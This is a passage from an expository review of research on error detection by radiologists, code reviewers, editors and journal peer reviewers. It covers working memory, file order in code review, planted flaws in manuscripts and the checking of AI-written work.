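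This division between the two processes is plausible and agrees with Raat and colleagues' finding that more time does not strengthen the gist. But the model depends on the assumption that the processes have these shapes, and other assumptions might fit the ratings equally well. The "normal" images in this experiment also came from cases with benign lesions or calcium deposits, so people had to tell harmless abnormalities from cancers.

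### How far to trust a first impression

Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, tested whether radiologists form the same first impression when they see a mammogram again. They had 39 readers rate 160 mammograms after seeing each for half a second, then repeat the task with the same images about seven weeks later. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the typical reader's two sets of ratings scored 0.52. Only 13 readers reached 0.6, which the researchers treat as the minimum for a reliable measure. Agreement between different readers was lower, at 0.31.

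However, when the researchers averaged all 39 readers' ratings for each image, the averages from the two rounds agreed at 0.96. Something in the images consistently makes them look more or less suspicious, but individual readers detect it unreliably.

High suspicion ratings were more informative than low ones. The set contained 40 cancers, 40 normal images and 80 earlier images from women who were later diagnosed with cancer. The 20 images that a reader rated most suspicious included, on average, 11 cancers and 2 normal images. The 20 rated least suspicious included 5 cancers and 4 normal images, about what a random selection would contain. These cancers were difficult to detect, since one of the two radiologists who originally screened each woman had missed hers. Even so, a reader who sees nothing wrong at first has little reason to stop looking.

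Most strong suspicions would also be false alarms in routine screening. By these figures, readers strongly suspected about 28% of the cancers and 5% of the normal images. If the same rates held in a screening programme where 4 women in 1,000 have cancer, only about 2% of the women whose mammograms aroused strong suspicion would have it, though that is more than five times the rate among all the women screened.

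The first impression may still add something to a careful reading. In Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2021), *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans*, 19 radiologists judged the same 60 cases after a half-second view, with an average AUC of 0.77, and in normal viewing, with an average of 0.90. Those who did best at a glance were not reliably the best in normal viewing, though with only 19 people the study could have missed a moderate relationship. For the cancers, how suspicious a radiologist found a case at a glance was almost unrelated to how suspicious they found it after a full reading.

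When the researchers multiplied each radiologist's two scores together, AUC rose by about 3% on average. The gain is small, but it suggests that radiologists sometimes overrule a useful first impression because they can't find anything to justify it. For normal cases, stronger first impressions of abnormality went with slightly higher suspicion in the full reading, so these impressions may also contribute to false alarms.

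Brennan and colleagues suggest recording the first impression before the normal reading begins. If a mammogram seemed abnormal at a glance but the radiologist then found nothing, a second radiologist could read it too. The second radiologist would have a reason to look harder, but would still have to find any lesion and work out what it is.

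## Programmers reviewing code: what predicts the defects they find

Code reviewers can find some mistakes, or find them easily, only by combining information from separate parts of the code. Software researchers call these delocalized defects.

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, put one into a change that lets users rearrange the columns of a file browser. One part of the change, slightly shortened here, defines what happens when a column moves:

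```
void columnMoved(int from, int to) {
    ...
    ExtendedAttribute ea = extAttrs.remove(from - 1);
    extAttrs.add(to - 1, ea);
}
```

Another part uses that definition when the user drags a column:

```
columnMoved(e.getToIndex(), e.getFromIndex());
```

The definition takes the old position first and the new one second, but the second piece of code passes them in reverse. If the user drags column 2 to position 5, the program records that column 5 has moved to position 2. Both positions are whole numbers, so the computer accepts them in either order. Each piece looks normal, and a reviewer who reads the second has to remember the order in the first or go back and check it. The definition also contains two local defects, both off-by-one limits, which a reviewer could spot without looking anywhere else.

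### Working memory

Baum and colleagues suspected that people with more working memory would be better at finding delocalized defects. They asked 50 software developers, 46 of them professionals, to use a web browser to review one small code change and two larger ones. The changes came from jEdit, an open-source text editor that none of the developers had worked on. The changes contained 22 defects, six of them delocalized. Three of the 22 were already in the original code, and the researchers added the rest.

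Afterwards, 45 of the developers took a memory test in which they had to remember letters while doing simple arithmetic. The researchers then calculated Kendall's τ, a correlation that compares every pair of reviewers. It is 1 if the reviewer with the better memory always found more defects, and 0 if memory made no difference. They also calculated τ for other characteristics of the reviewers.

| Correlation (τ) with the number of defects found | All defects | Delocalized | Local |
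|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing | .35 | .44 | .28 |
| Professional experience in software development | .24 | .24 | .21 |
| How often the person reviews code | .20 | .31 | .13 |
| Working memory score | .05 | .24 | −.01 |
| How often the person programs | .07 | .10 | .03 |
| Experience with Java, the language of the changes | .04 | .07 | .02 |

Working memory was associated with finding delocalized defects but not local ones. The association is weak (τ = .24). Leaving ties aside, this means that in a little over 60% of pairs of reviewers, the one with the better working memory found more delocalized defects. Baum and colleagues call the association "moderate" in their summary and "rather small" in their results. Their plot suggests that reviewers need a good working memory to find many of these defects, but that it isn't enough, since some with high scores found few.

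This pattern makes sense if reviewers have to hold one part of the code in mind while they read another. But working memory is closely tied to general intelligence, which could help people find delocalized defects in other ways. The developers' scores were also bunched near the top of the scale, which may have hidden a stronger association.

The reviewers in this experiment did not know the program, so they could not use knowledge of how its parts fit together to reduce the load on working memory. Working memory may matter less for someone who reviews the same program every week.

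### Small and large changes

The small change had 31 lines of code and three defects. One larger change had 490 lines and nine defects, and the other had 233 lines and ten defects. On average, reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% of those in the larger ones.

Some defects were harder to find than others, so Baum and colleagues also compared how often reviewers found the same kind of defect, two values in the wrong order, in small and large changes. In the small change, 38 of the 50 reviewers (76%) found it. The 490-line change contained two such swaps. Of the 25 people who reviewed this change before the other large one, nine (36%) found the first swap and eight (32%) found the second. Ten of the 25 found the swap in the small change but then missed the first one in the large change, and nobody did the reverse.

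Fatigue is probably not the main reason for the drop. Everyone reviewed the small change first, but people found the swaps in the 490-line change about equally often whether it was their second review or their third. Overloaded working memory might explain the drop. If it did, people with lower memory scores should have been affected more, but the researchers found no reliable sign of this.

Reviewers may have read the large changes less carefully. On average, they spent 8.5 minutes on the 31-line change (about 4 lines a minute) and 24 minutes on the 490-line change (about 20 lines a minute). These rates exaggerate the difference, because people were still getting used to the task during the first review and much of the 490-line change was code that had only moved. But the table also shows that time spent was the best predictor of defects found, with about one more defect for each extra 15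 minutes of reviewing.

That doesn't prove that making people review for longer would help. The developers chose how long to spend, so those who took longer may have been more motivated. They may also have needed the extra time to write up what they had found.

Reviewers in ordinary jobs may well find a smaller share of the defects than the participants did. Only 50 of the 92 people who submitted the first review finished all three, and those who dropped out had done worse on the first. The researchers also told people to comment whenever they suspected a defect. And the defects were unusually common. One participant wrote, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". People usually become more reluctant to flag errors when errors are rarer.

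If large changes are hard to review, splitting them up might help. Di Biase and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, with 28 professional developers and students. The change they used, about 100 lines in seven files, gave an enemy in a computer game new behaviour and reorganised some existing code. Half of the participants received it as a single pull request (a submission of code for review). The others received two pull requests, one with the new behaviour and one with the reorganised code.

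The change contained three deliberately inserted defects. The 14 people given a single pull request found 20 of a possible 42, and the 14 given two found 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups took about the same time, but the group with a single pull request raised six false alarms, compared with one in the other group. In one false alarm, a reviewer objected that only one class (a unit of the program) used a certain method, when several others used it too.

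Splitting the change may therefore have improved reviewers' sensitivity by reducing false alarms, even though it did not help them find more defects. Seven false alarms are too few to be confident about this, and the researchers tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. The change was also small to begin with, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone splits a change of 34 files.

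### Experience, practice and familiarity

Professional experience had a correlation of .24 with the number of defects that Baum's reviewers found, and the height of the reviewer's screen had a correlation of .21. Experience was not in the combination of factors that best predicted the results. For defects in general, the best predictor was review time alone. For delocalized defects, the best combination was review time, working memory, how often people reviewed code, and whether they took part under supervision at a company or on their own online.

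How often people reviewed code was a better predictor of the delocalized defects they found than how often they programmed (.31 against .10). This supports distinguishing reviewing experience from programming experience, though a sample of 50 is too small to establish how large the difference is.

In *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a code change with two seeded defects. Their experience as professionals, with Java and with code review did not reliably predict whether they found either defect. People who had recently reviewed code more often were somewhat less likely to find one of the two. That may be a fluke, since it was one of 16 estimates, and about one in 20 should look reliable by chance alone.

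These results leave open whether experts are better than novices, because only one of Baum's 50 reviewers had no professional experience and 40 had at least three years of it. If most of the improvement comes in the first few years, a comparison of developers with five and fifteen years of experience will miss it. Finding two defects is also a crude measure of skill, which makes real differences harder to detect. But the results do suggest that knowing working developers' years of experience won't help a manager much in predicting how many defects each would find.

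Familiarity with the code may be more useful than general experience, but the evidence is thin. Both experiments deliberately used code that was new to the participants. Di Biase and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bosu, Greiler and Bird in which developers who had previously changed a file made a higher proportion of useful comments when they reviewed it. However, a useful comment need not point out a defect. Someone who knows a file may also know its conventions, and pointing these out can save the author time.

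### Chunking ability in debugging

Years of experience might be a poor predictor because people learn different amounts in the same time. Vessey (1984) tried to measure more directly what programmers had learned. She studied 16 programmers at a government computer centre in Brisbane while they debugged a sales-report program in COBOL, a language for business software. They received examples of the correct and incorrect output, and thought aloud as they looked for the cause.

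The program used markers called flags to record when, for example, the report moved on to a new customer. Vessey had removed a line that reset one of these flags, so the program kept printing information it should have printed only once. In half of the sessions, the missing line belonged to a more deeply nested part of the program, which made the bug harder to find.

Vessey used two divisions of the programmers into eight experts and eight novices. Managers made the first, mostly by how long people had worked as programmers. For the second, she used the recordings to count how often people switched between activities, went back to check what the problem was, and moved to a different place in the material. She reasoned that if experts can take in a program in larger chunks, they should work through it smoothly, without rereading.

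| | Experts' average time | Novices' average time | Variation in time explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' division | 20 min 24 s | 23 min 19 s | 36.1% |
| Division by chunking ability | 15 min 40 s | 28 min 3 s | 73.7% |

The percentages also include the effect of the bug's difficulty, so chunking ability alone did not explain the 73.7%. All five programmers who proposed a wrong correction were in the group with poor chunking ability. The fastest of the 16 had been a professional programmer for only two weeks.

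The comparison is partly circular, though. Vessey counted switches and returns in the same sessions she timed, and someone who takes 30 minutes has more opportunity to switch and return than someone who takes ten. A person could also jump around a program because they are stuck for reasons unrelated to chunking. A fairer test would measure chunking on one program and debugging on another.

In Vessey's recordings, experts' first guesses about the cause were no better than novices', but experts were less committed to them. Four novices settled on an explanation early and then failed either to work out how the program was organised or to check their correction properly. Two novices kept changing the program, hoping one of the changes would work.

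Debugging also differs from review because the programmer already knows that there is a bug. Vessey's programmers could see its effects, so their main task was diagnosis, whereas a reviewer usually has no incorrect output to start from. One of the programmers pointed out the error after 13 and a half minutes, then spent almost twice as long convincing himself that he was right, because he had not yet understood how the program worked. A reviewer could have written a useful comment long before the programmer was convinced.

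### Reading everything first

Some researchers have studied how reviewers read instead of what they know. In 2006, Uwano and colleagues tracked the eyes of people reviewing source code and noticed that many read through all of it before examining particular lines. They called this first reading a scan. According to Di Biase and colleagues, people who scanned too briefly took longer to find the defects. Sharif, Falcone and Maletic repeated the experiment in 2012 and also found that people who scanned for longer found the defect faster.

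A programmer's scan of the code resembles a radiologist's first look at an X-ray, except that the programmer has to read to get an overall impression. The scan might help by showing what each part of the program is for, which makes a line that doesn't fit easier to notice later. Alternatively, better programmers may both scan for longer and find defects faster. Researchers would have to assign some people to scan and others not to in order to tell these explanations apart.

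Vessey's results give only weak support for reading first. The three programmers who started to familiarise themselves with the program before comparing the correct and incorrect output were all in her expert group. But other experts began with the output, and she concluded that the order made no difference to how well people solved the problem.

If good reviewers succeed mainly because of their method, other people should be able to copy it. Checklists are the simplest way to pass on a method, and software companies have used them for decades. In an experiment with 70 developers from an outsourcing company in India, some reviewed three code changes without guidance, some used a checklist, and some used a guided version that led them through the review step by step. Neither form of help improved results consistently. Developers who used the guided version did better on the small change, and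 those who used the ordinary checklist did better on one of the two large ones.

Most of these developers rarely reviewed code, and they found few defects under any condition, so the task may have been too hard for the experiment to show a benefit. Developers who reported a higher mental load did better, perhaps because they were trying harder. This contradicted the idea that checklists would help by reducing mental effort.

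Some reading methods are also designed for delocalized defects. Baum and colleagues describe one by Dunsmore and colleagues, who found that it did not reliably increase the share of defects that people caught. In a later experiment, other researchers found that it increased the number of defects caught per hour. Such a method can apparently save reviewers some time, but there is little sign that it can replace whatever the best reviewers know.

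### The order of files

Popular review tools such as GitHub and Gerrit list the files of a change in alphabetical order, and most reviewers start at the top. They therefore tend to be fresher when they read a file called `Account` than when they read one called `Warehouse`.

Fregnan and colleagues tested whether file order matters by varying it at random. Their code change had five files of 44 to 63 lines each, with one defect in the first file and another in the last. They switched those two files for about half of the 106 participants. They did not tell participants about the planted defects.

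In one file, a comment said that customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get a 10% discount, but the code gave it only to those above level 2 and below level 5, so customers at level 2 got no discount. In the other file, the code looked up a shipping charge for each country. The line for the UK was missing the `break` instruction after it that would have made the program stop there, so the program went on to the next line and doubled the charge.

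| | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount defect | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Shipping defect | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the discount defect were 64% lower when its file came last. Odds are the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who didn't, so they fell from 34/22 to 18/32. The probability of finding it fell by less, about 41%, from 61% to 36%.

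For the shipping defect, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance. But with only about 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size. The estimated effects on the two defects are also too uncertain to show that position matters more for one than the other.

Both defects were local, so forgetting something from another file does not explain why people missed them. They may have paid less attention as they went on, or stopped too soon. The first file was visible on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. When the researchers showed participants the defects afterwards and asked whether file position had influenced their performance, about three quarters said no.

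In *Breaking the Alphabet*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) surveyed 1,355 developers. Only 10% considered alphabetical file order the best, and about 64% thought it might make them miss bugs or were unsure whether it did.

It is less clear what order would be better. Baum and colleagues also tested this by putting related parts of a change next to each other in some reviews and far apart in others. Separating related parts is much milder than scrambling the lines of a program, but it should still make delocalized defects harder to find. Reviewers found a median of 10.1 defects per hour when related parts were together and 7.0 when they were far apart. Results varied so much between reviewers that this difference could be due to chance, and the means were closer, at 9.9 and 9.1.

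### Position and bugs in real projects

Experiments with five short files may not reflect real projects. Fregnan and colleagues also examined 219,476 pull requests on GitHub and found that files further down the list received fewer comments. This held after they accounted for how many lines had changed, whether the file contained tests, and how many people had commented. But reviewers comment on many things besides defects, so fewer comments need not mean more missed bugs.

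In a second study, *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) tried to count the missed bugs directly. They analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects. If the next pull request to change a file included a bug fix to it, they assumed the earlier review had missed a bug, which they called a latent bug. They recognised bug fixes by words such as "fix", "error" and "crash" in the developers' descriptions.

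The share of files with a latent bug rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in position 30. Files with latent bugs were in position 8.95 on average, and the others in position 8.58. This difference is tiny, but with so many files even a tiny difference is statistically reliable.

Unlike Fregnan's experiment, this study can't show that position caused the difference, because nobody assigned the files to positions at random. Alphabetical order depends on file and folder names, which reflect what the files do. If a project keeps its most complicated code in a folder called `utils`, those files will appear late in the list and may have more bugs for reasons unrelated to the review.

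File position is also related to the size of the change. Every change has a file in position 1, but only changes with at least 30 files have one in position 30, so the two percentages describe different sets of changes. The share of files with latent bugs also varied with size. It was more than 60% in changes with two or three files, 35% in changes with ten, and more than 59% in those with twenty or more. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context and very large ones give them too much to read. But the sharp dip at ten files is surprising, and may have more to do with the kinds of changes that are that size.

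The measure of bugs is also rough. More than half of the files that developers changed again were counted as having had a latent bug, which seems high. A later fix may correct a fault that arose after the review or that no reviewer could have seen.

Files that later turned out to have bugs had received slightly more comments. Reviewers probably comment more on complicated files, which also have more bugs, so this doesn't show that comments are useless. But a long discussion of a file is poor evidence that reviewers found everything. For each additional file in a change, the odds that any given file received a comment fell by about 9%.

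### Code labelled as AI-written

Reviewers also bring expectations about who wrote the code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) told 32 software practitioners that an AI tool had written parts of the code, to test how this label affects reviewers. People had actually written all of it, since it came from versions of two open-source projects from before October 2021, when AI coding tools were not yet in common use.

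The participants worked at 20 organisations and had an average of seven years' experience. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. In two of the files, certain passages were labelled as the output of a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI, with the prompt supposedly used to generate them. Other participants saw the same passages without labels, so any difference in how people read them had to come from the label.

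People looked at a passage of code for longer when it had a label. The difference was negligible for short, simple passages, but about 5 seconds (33%) for a complicated passage of six lines and 15 seconds (60%) for one of 25 lines. The length of their eye movements did not change. Khojah and colleagues regard shorter movements as a sign of more thorough reading, so they conclude that people spent more time on the labelled code without reading it more thoroughly. That conclusion depends on how well the length of eye movements measures thoroughness. Someone who reads a passage twice in the same way has arguably been more thorough, but their eye movements would be no shorter.

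The reviewers probably spent some of the extra time using the instruction. In interviews afterwards, 14 people said they had used it, either to check that the code did what someone had asked for or to understand the code's purpose. Checking the code against the instruction could reveal errors that reading the code alone would not, because the reviewer has a separate statement of what the code should do.

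Twenty people said they judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. The other 12 looked for different things, depending on what they expected from AI. Those who trusted it more looked for poor style and inconsistencies, while those who trusted it less focused on errors in logic. Either expectation could lead a reviewer to overlook the other kind of problem, much as training in program design may have made Davies's students worse at spotting simple slips.

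A game developer said that strangely complicated code probably has a reason behind it if a human wrote it, but immediately looks suspicious if an AI did. The AI label may therefore have made this developer more willing to treat an oddity as an error. The researchers planted faults in all four files but did not score who found them, so it is unknown whether the extra seconds helped anyone catch an error.

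## Editors and peer reviewers: detecting a problem and saying what it is

An editor who writes "awkward" in a margin has detected a problem but not diagnosed it. In 1986, Linda Flower, John Hayes, Linda Carey, Karen Schriver and James Stratman built a model of revision around this difference, and published a fuller version in 1987. They developed the model from recordings of writers thinking aloud as they worked. Guislain (1988) goes through the 1987 version step by step in *Revision*.

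### From reading to repair

Suppose the manager of a swimming pool sends an editor this invented paragraph for a leaflet for parents:

> Pursuant to clause 4, children must register before they can recieve lessons. The pool is 250 metres long. When a child first meets the instructor, they will need a towel. Lessons are free for under-fives, who pay £3. See above for how to register.

The editor begins with a usually unspoken idea of what the job involves, which Flower and colleagues call the task definition. An editor who thinks the job is to correct the English will look for misspellings and bad grammar, while one who thinks it is to get children registered will also ask whether a parent could register a child after reading the leaflet.

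The editor then reads to evaluate. This takes all the skills used in reading to understand, plus some thought about how the intended readers will react. Different skills reveal different problems.

| What the editor does | Problem this can reveal | Example in the leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises words | Spelling mistake | "recieve" |
| Works out what words refer to | Ambiguity | "they" could mean the child or the instructor |
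| Draws inferences | Inconsistency | Free lessons that cost £3 |
| Uses knowledge of the world | Factual error | Swimming pools are hardly ever 250 metres long |
| Infers what the writer wants | Poor organisation | The writer wants parents to register, but there are no instructions "above" |
| Considers the readers | Wrong tone | "Pursuant to clause 4" |

Detection may be only a vague sense of a problem, such as "parents won't get this". In the model, the editor diagnoses the problem by recognising it as a known kind, such as a reference to something that isn't there. Flower and colleagues compared this skill to chess masters' recognition of positions, and described it as the ability "to see a problem in the text as a meaningful, familiar pattern". The editor can diagnose a contradiction between "free" and "£3" without knowing which is right.

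The editor can then ignore the problem, put it off, look for more information, rewrite the passage or revise it. Asking the manager about the £3 would be looking for information. Rewriting means expressing the gist in new words, which doesn't require a diagnosis. Revising means keeping the text and fixing a diagnosed problem with a known remedy, such as replacing "they" with "the child". *What Triggers Revision?* (Hayes, 2004) renamed this last option "repairing" because "revision" is also the name of the whole process.

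Rewriting can remove problems that the editor never noticed. An editor who starts again with "To book a lesson, ask at the front desk" also removes the ambiguous "they". Rewriting can also hide an error. If the editor writes "Under-fives swim free" when the lessons actually cost £3, the leaflet no longer contradicts itself but still gives the wrong price.

### The coach's letter

In the 1986 study, students, teachers and professional writers had to turn a letter into a handout for first-year students. The letter, from a college coach to a colleague, was about taking part in college sports and contained planted problems. According to Anne Becker's *A Review of Writing Model Research Based on Cognitive Processes*, the experts detected only 58% of these problems, but 91% were gone from their finished handouts. At least 33% of the planted problems therefore disappeared without being detected.

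Flower and colleagues gave two explanations. An expert who finds a problem with the whole text deals with that first and stops searching for smaller ones. Also, rewriting a passage with many problems is quicker than fixing them one by one. A clean final draft is therefore poor evidence of what an editor noticed. Someone who can only comment on a text or approve it can't accidentally fix unnoticed problems by rewriting.

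The students had more trouble detecting the planted problems and added many new ones as they rewrote. Becker doesn't give the students' detection rate or the share of problems that either group diagnosed. Novices tended to rewrite because they expected it to be easier, although composing new text puts a heavy load on working memory. Experts also rewrote, but they knew they had other options. Guislain adds that experts sometimes ignored a problem on purpose, while inexperienced writers often ignored problems by default.

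Experts and students differed most on problems that involve the whole text. In the 1987 study, novices were less likely than experts to infer the gist of a text, work out what its writer intended or consider what its readers needed. A novice might therefore correct "recieve" in the leaflet and not notice that parents still can't register. Novices may also work mostly on spelling and grammar because they notice those problems more easily and automatically.

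Other studies found a similar difference. In Sommers (1980), *Revision Strategies of Student Writers and Experienced Adult Writers*, 20 first-year students and 20 experienced writers, including journalists and editors, each wrote three essays and revised each one twice. The students mostly tried to improve the wording, while the experienced writers also looked for a better shape for their argument. But each writer revised their own essays, so the two groups were not working on the same problems.

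Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte partly dealt with this by asking expert adults to revise essays by inexperienced students. The experts made more changes that would alter a summary of the essay than the inexperienced writers did. However, each group had only six people, and counting changes is a rough measure of detection. When the experts revised their own work, they made fewer changes than advanced students did, perhaps because they had solved more of the problems before writing anything down.

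Recordings of people thinking aloud can miss problems that an editor notices but doesn't mention. This seems especially likely when recognition is fast and automatic, so the 58% may be too low. Talking might also change how people read. The recordings take a long time to analyse, so the samples are usually small. Horning studied nine professionals, and Roussel and Boivin, in *The Revision of Syntactic Errors Related to Complex Sentences in French L1*, studied 16 advanced secondary-school writers. In groups this small, one unusually careful person can noticeably change the average. The 58% also comes from a single letter, and easier planted problems would have produced a higher figure.

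### Knowing what the job is

Students may concentrate on words and sentences because their teachers have asked them to. When Susan Wall and Anthony Petrosky surveyed 248 first-year students in 1979, 70% said they had seldom or never had to revise beyond correcting errors. If teaching is the reason, part of the gap between students and experts could be a difference in how they define the task, which should be easy to change.

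Wallace and Hayes tested this in *Redefining Revision for Freshmen* by asking two groups of first-year students to revise the same text. One group first got eight minutes of instruction on revising a text as a whole, and the other was told only to make it better. The instructed students made more changes of this kind and produced better texts, and the benefit was not limited to a few of them. In Wallace, Hayes and colleagues (1996), *Better Revision in Eight Minutes?*, students prompted in this way also improved their drafts of college application letters more than other students did.

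The students couldn't have learned much in eight minutes, so they must already have known a lot of what they needed and not used it because their idea of the job was too narrow. These experiments don't show how much of the gap between students and experts comes from that narrow idea, because they included no experts and measured the quality of the texts, not the detection of planted problems. A broader definition of the task might also lead people to overlook simple slips, as training in program design may have done with Davies's students.

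Diagnosis seems harder to prompt than detection. Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter had 90 children in the fourth, sixth and eighth grades stop after each sentence they wrote. The children chose one of 11 ready-made evaluations, explained their choice, and then picked one of six ways to fix the sentence. Most of their evaluations were appropriate, but only the eighth-graders, who were about 13, could usually give a good reason for them. Becker reports that their changes usually didn't improve their writing, although 74% of the children thought the procedure made writing easier.

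Detecting many problems also requires knowledge of the subject. Any careful reader can see that free lessons shouldn't cost £3, but only someone who knew the pool's rules would notice if the leaflet gave the wrong starting age. The professionals in Horning's study, who included lawyers and members of the clergy, asked subject experts to comment on the substance of their writing.

Becker describes work by Denis Alamargot and Lucile Chanquoy, who argue that knowledge of the subject and skill with language both free up working memory while people write. If this also applies to reviewing, a reviewer who knows the subject would have more attention left for everything else. That doesn't settle whether subject knowledge or language skill helps reviewers catch more errors.

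Reviewers also have to imagine what other readers don't know. In *What Can Document Designers Learn from Usability Testing?*, Schriver taught writers using the recorded responses of people trying to use a document. The writers became significantly better at anticipating readers' needs. Editors rarely get such feedback, because readers who give up on a confusing leaflet don't usually write in to say which sentence confused them.

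### Journal reviewers and planted flaws

Peer reviewers usually have the subject knowledge that a general editor lacks. Journals choose them from researchers in the field to judge a manuscript before publication. Several journals have tested how many errors reviewers catch.

In 1998, William Baxt and colleagues described a test in which the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent its reviewers a fictitious report of a drug trial with ten major errors. The 203 people who returned a review found about a third of these errors on average. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* notes that 68% of the reviewers also didn't realise that the report's results didn't support its conclusions.

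Reviewers who recommended rejecting the manuscript found 39% of the major errors, compared with 30% for those who wanted it revised and 17% for those who would have accepted it. The 39% may be an underestimate, because a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw has little reason to list nine others. Similarly, the experts with the coach's letter stopped looking for small problems once they had found a large one. But this can't explain why those who recommended acceptance found so few.

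The *BMJ*, a general medical journal, later ran a larger test with 607 of its reviewers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analysed the trial in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*. The researchers randomly assigned the reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training, and sent them all the same three papers over the course of the study. The papers were real reports of randomised trials, with the authors' names removed and nine major and five minor errors added to each.

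*Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers took part, depending on which paper they reviewed. They found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training made little difference.

The error reviewers noticed most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection reported it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. Random assignment makes this kind of trial trustworthy, so reviewers would be expected to check it. Even so, many missed the flaw or didn't think it worth mentioning.

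These results are not unusual. *The Peer Review Process* describes another experiment from 1998, in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper and no reviewer found more than five. Reviewers also miss problems that nobody added deliberately. According to *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*, reviewers found only a fifth of the deficiencies in how a set of real trials had been reported.

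### Why qualified people miss so much

*(Errors in statistical tests)3* points out that reviewers seldom have the data or computer code behind a paper, and wouldn't have time to check them anyway. This helps explain why they miss errors in ordinary reviewing, but it is a weaker explanation in these experiments, because the researchers put the errors into the manuscripts themselves. The rarity of errors is not a good explanation either, since a paper with nine major errors has far more than reviewers would normally expect.

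How reviewers understand their task may partly explain the results. A journal wants to know whether it should publish a paper, and a reviewer can answer that without listing every fault. But if a wrong idea of the task were the main difficulty, we might expect training to have helped more, as eight minutes of instruction helped the students. Reviewers may also have noticed some errors and left them out of their reports. The experiments counted what people wrote down, so they can't show whether a reviewer missed an error or chose not to mention it. The figures also leave out false alarms.

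The low catch rates show that being qualified in a field is not enough to find most of the serious errors in a paper. Expertise may still help, since novices might have found even fewer errors and none of these results compares the two groups. The reviewers in these experiments were also experts by reputation. Alam and Patel (2015), in *Peer review*, explain that their journal picks reviewers for their standing and their knowledge of the subject and methods, and assumes that such people will review well. They acknowledge that this assumption is untested.

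Some reviewers seem to be better than others. If every *BMJ* reviewer had the same 29% chance of catching each error, independently of the other errors, their scores on the first paper would have had a standard deviation of about 1.4 errors. It was actually 1.9, so the reviewers probably differed in skill, effort or how much they chose to write. At another medical journal, editors rated the quality of reviews from 1 to 5. Among 124 reviewers who also read a fictitious manuscript, these ratings correlated at 0.53 with the number of flaws the reviewers reported in it.

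A reviewer's background is a poor guide to how well they review. *Peer Review* cites a study by Callaham and Tercier in which no identifiable type of formal training or experience predicted how well people reviewed. Similarly, programmers' years of experience are only weakly related to how many defects they find. An editor who wants to know which reviewers catch errors would do better to look at their past reviews, or test them with planted errors, than to read their CVs.

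Using several reviewers helps, but less than it might seem. If reviewers worked independently and each had a 29% chance of catching any given error, two together would catch about half of the errors and three would catch 64%. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because they tend to notice the same conspicuous errors and miss the same subtle ones.

Journals can tolerate these rates partly because reviewers are not the first to check a paper. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that every publication system relies on authors to check their own work first, and that this check is missing when AI agents produce more than a researcher can read. They estimate that it would take months to fully review the notes, drafts and proofs their own agents wrote within a few weeks. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and a computer had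 verified some of the proofs. How reassuring this is about the rest of the checked work depends on how good the checking was. A reviewer with the *BMJ* catch rate would miss, on average, 71% of major errors.

Suppose a paper starts with ten errors and its author finds seven before submitting it. Two reviewers who together catch half of the remaining three would leave one or two. If an agent wrote the paper and nobody checked it before review, the same reviewers would leave five.

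## Holding a long document in mind: memory and cross-checking

A reviewer can find some errors only by comparing pages that each look fine alone, as with a delocalized defect in code. Suppose an AI agent writes a 45-page report for a city council on replacing its street lamps. On page 3, the agent puts the number of lamps at 12,400 and the yearly saving at £310,000, or £25 a lamp. But a table on page 41 gives the number of lamps in each of the city's four districts, and these add up to 11,400.

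Nobody can check every pair of statements in a long document. With *n* statements there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 30 statements that could conflict make 435 pairs, which would take 36 minutes to compare at five seconds each. A report with 300 such statements has 44,850 pairs, which would take about 62 hours. Reviewers therefore depend on memory, and will notice that page 41 contradicts page 3 only if something reminds them of what page 3 said.

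### Long-term working memory

Working memory holds only a few chunks, far too few for a 40-page document. In 1995, Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that skilled people get around this limit by storing what they need in long-term memory and keeping only cues to it in mind, a skill they called long-term working memory. Delaney (2018) explains in *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory in Contemporary Expertise* that this is a practised way of using ordinary long-term memory, not an extra memory store. Many psychologists had thought long-term memory too slow and unreliable for this.

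The process starts with meaningful encoding, or linking new information to what the person already knows. A man known as DD, who trained himself to repeat long strings of digits, might store 4, 6, 4 as the start of a ten-mile running time of 46 minutes and forty-something seconds. Experts also learn to anticipate how they will use information. Given the same physics problem, a novice may store "there's a pulley", while an expert may store "it's a force problem".

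The person also needs a way to retrieve what they have stored. A retrieval structure is a stable set of cues that someone can recall later. In the method of loci, for example, people imagine each item at a place on a familiar route, then mentally retrace the route. Hambrick's (1998) summary of Ericsson and Kintsch's paper describes a waiter called JC who linked each dish to earlier orders in the same category, such as main courses.

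When the information is needed, working memory has to hold only a cue to it. If that cue is part of the structure, a single retrieval brings the information back in about 0.4 seconds.

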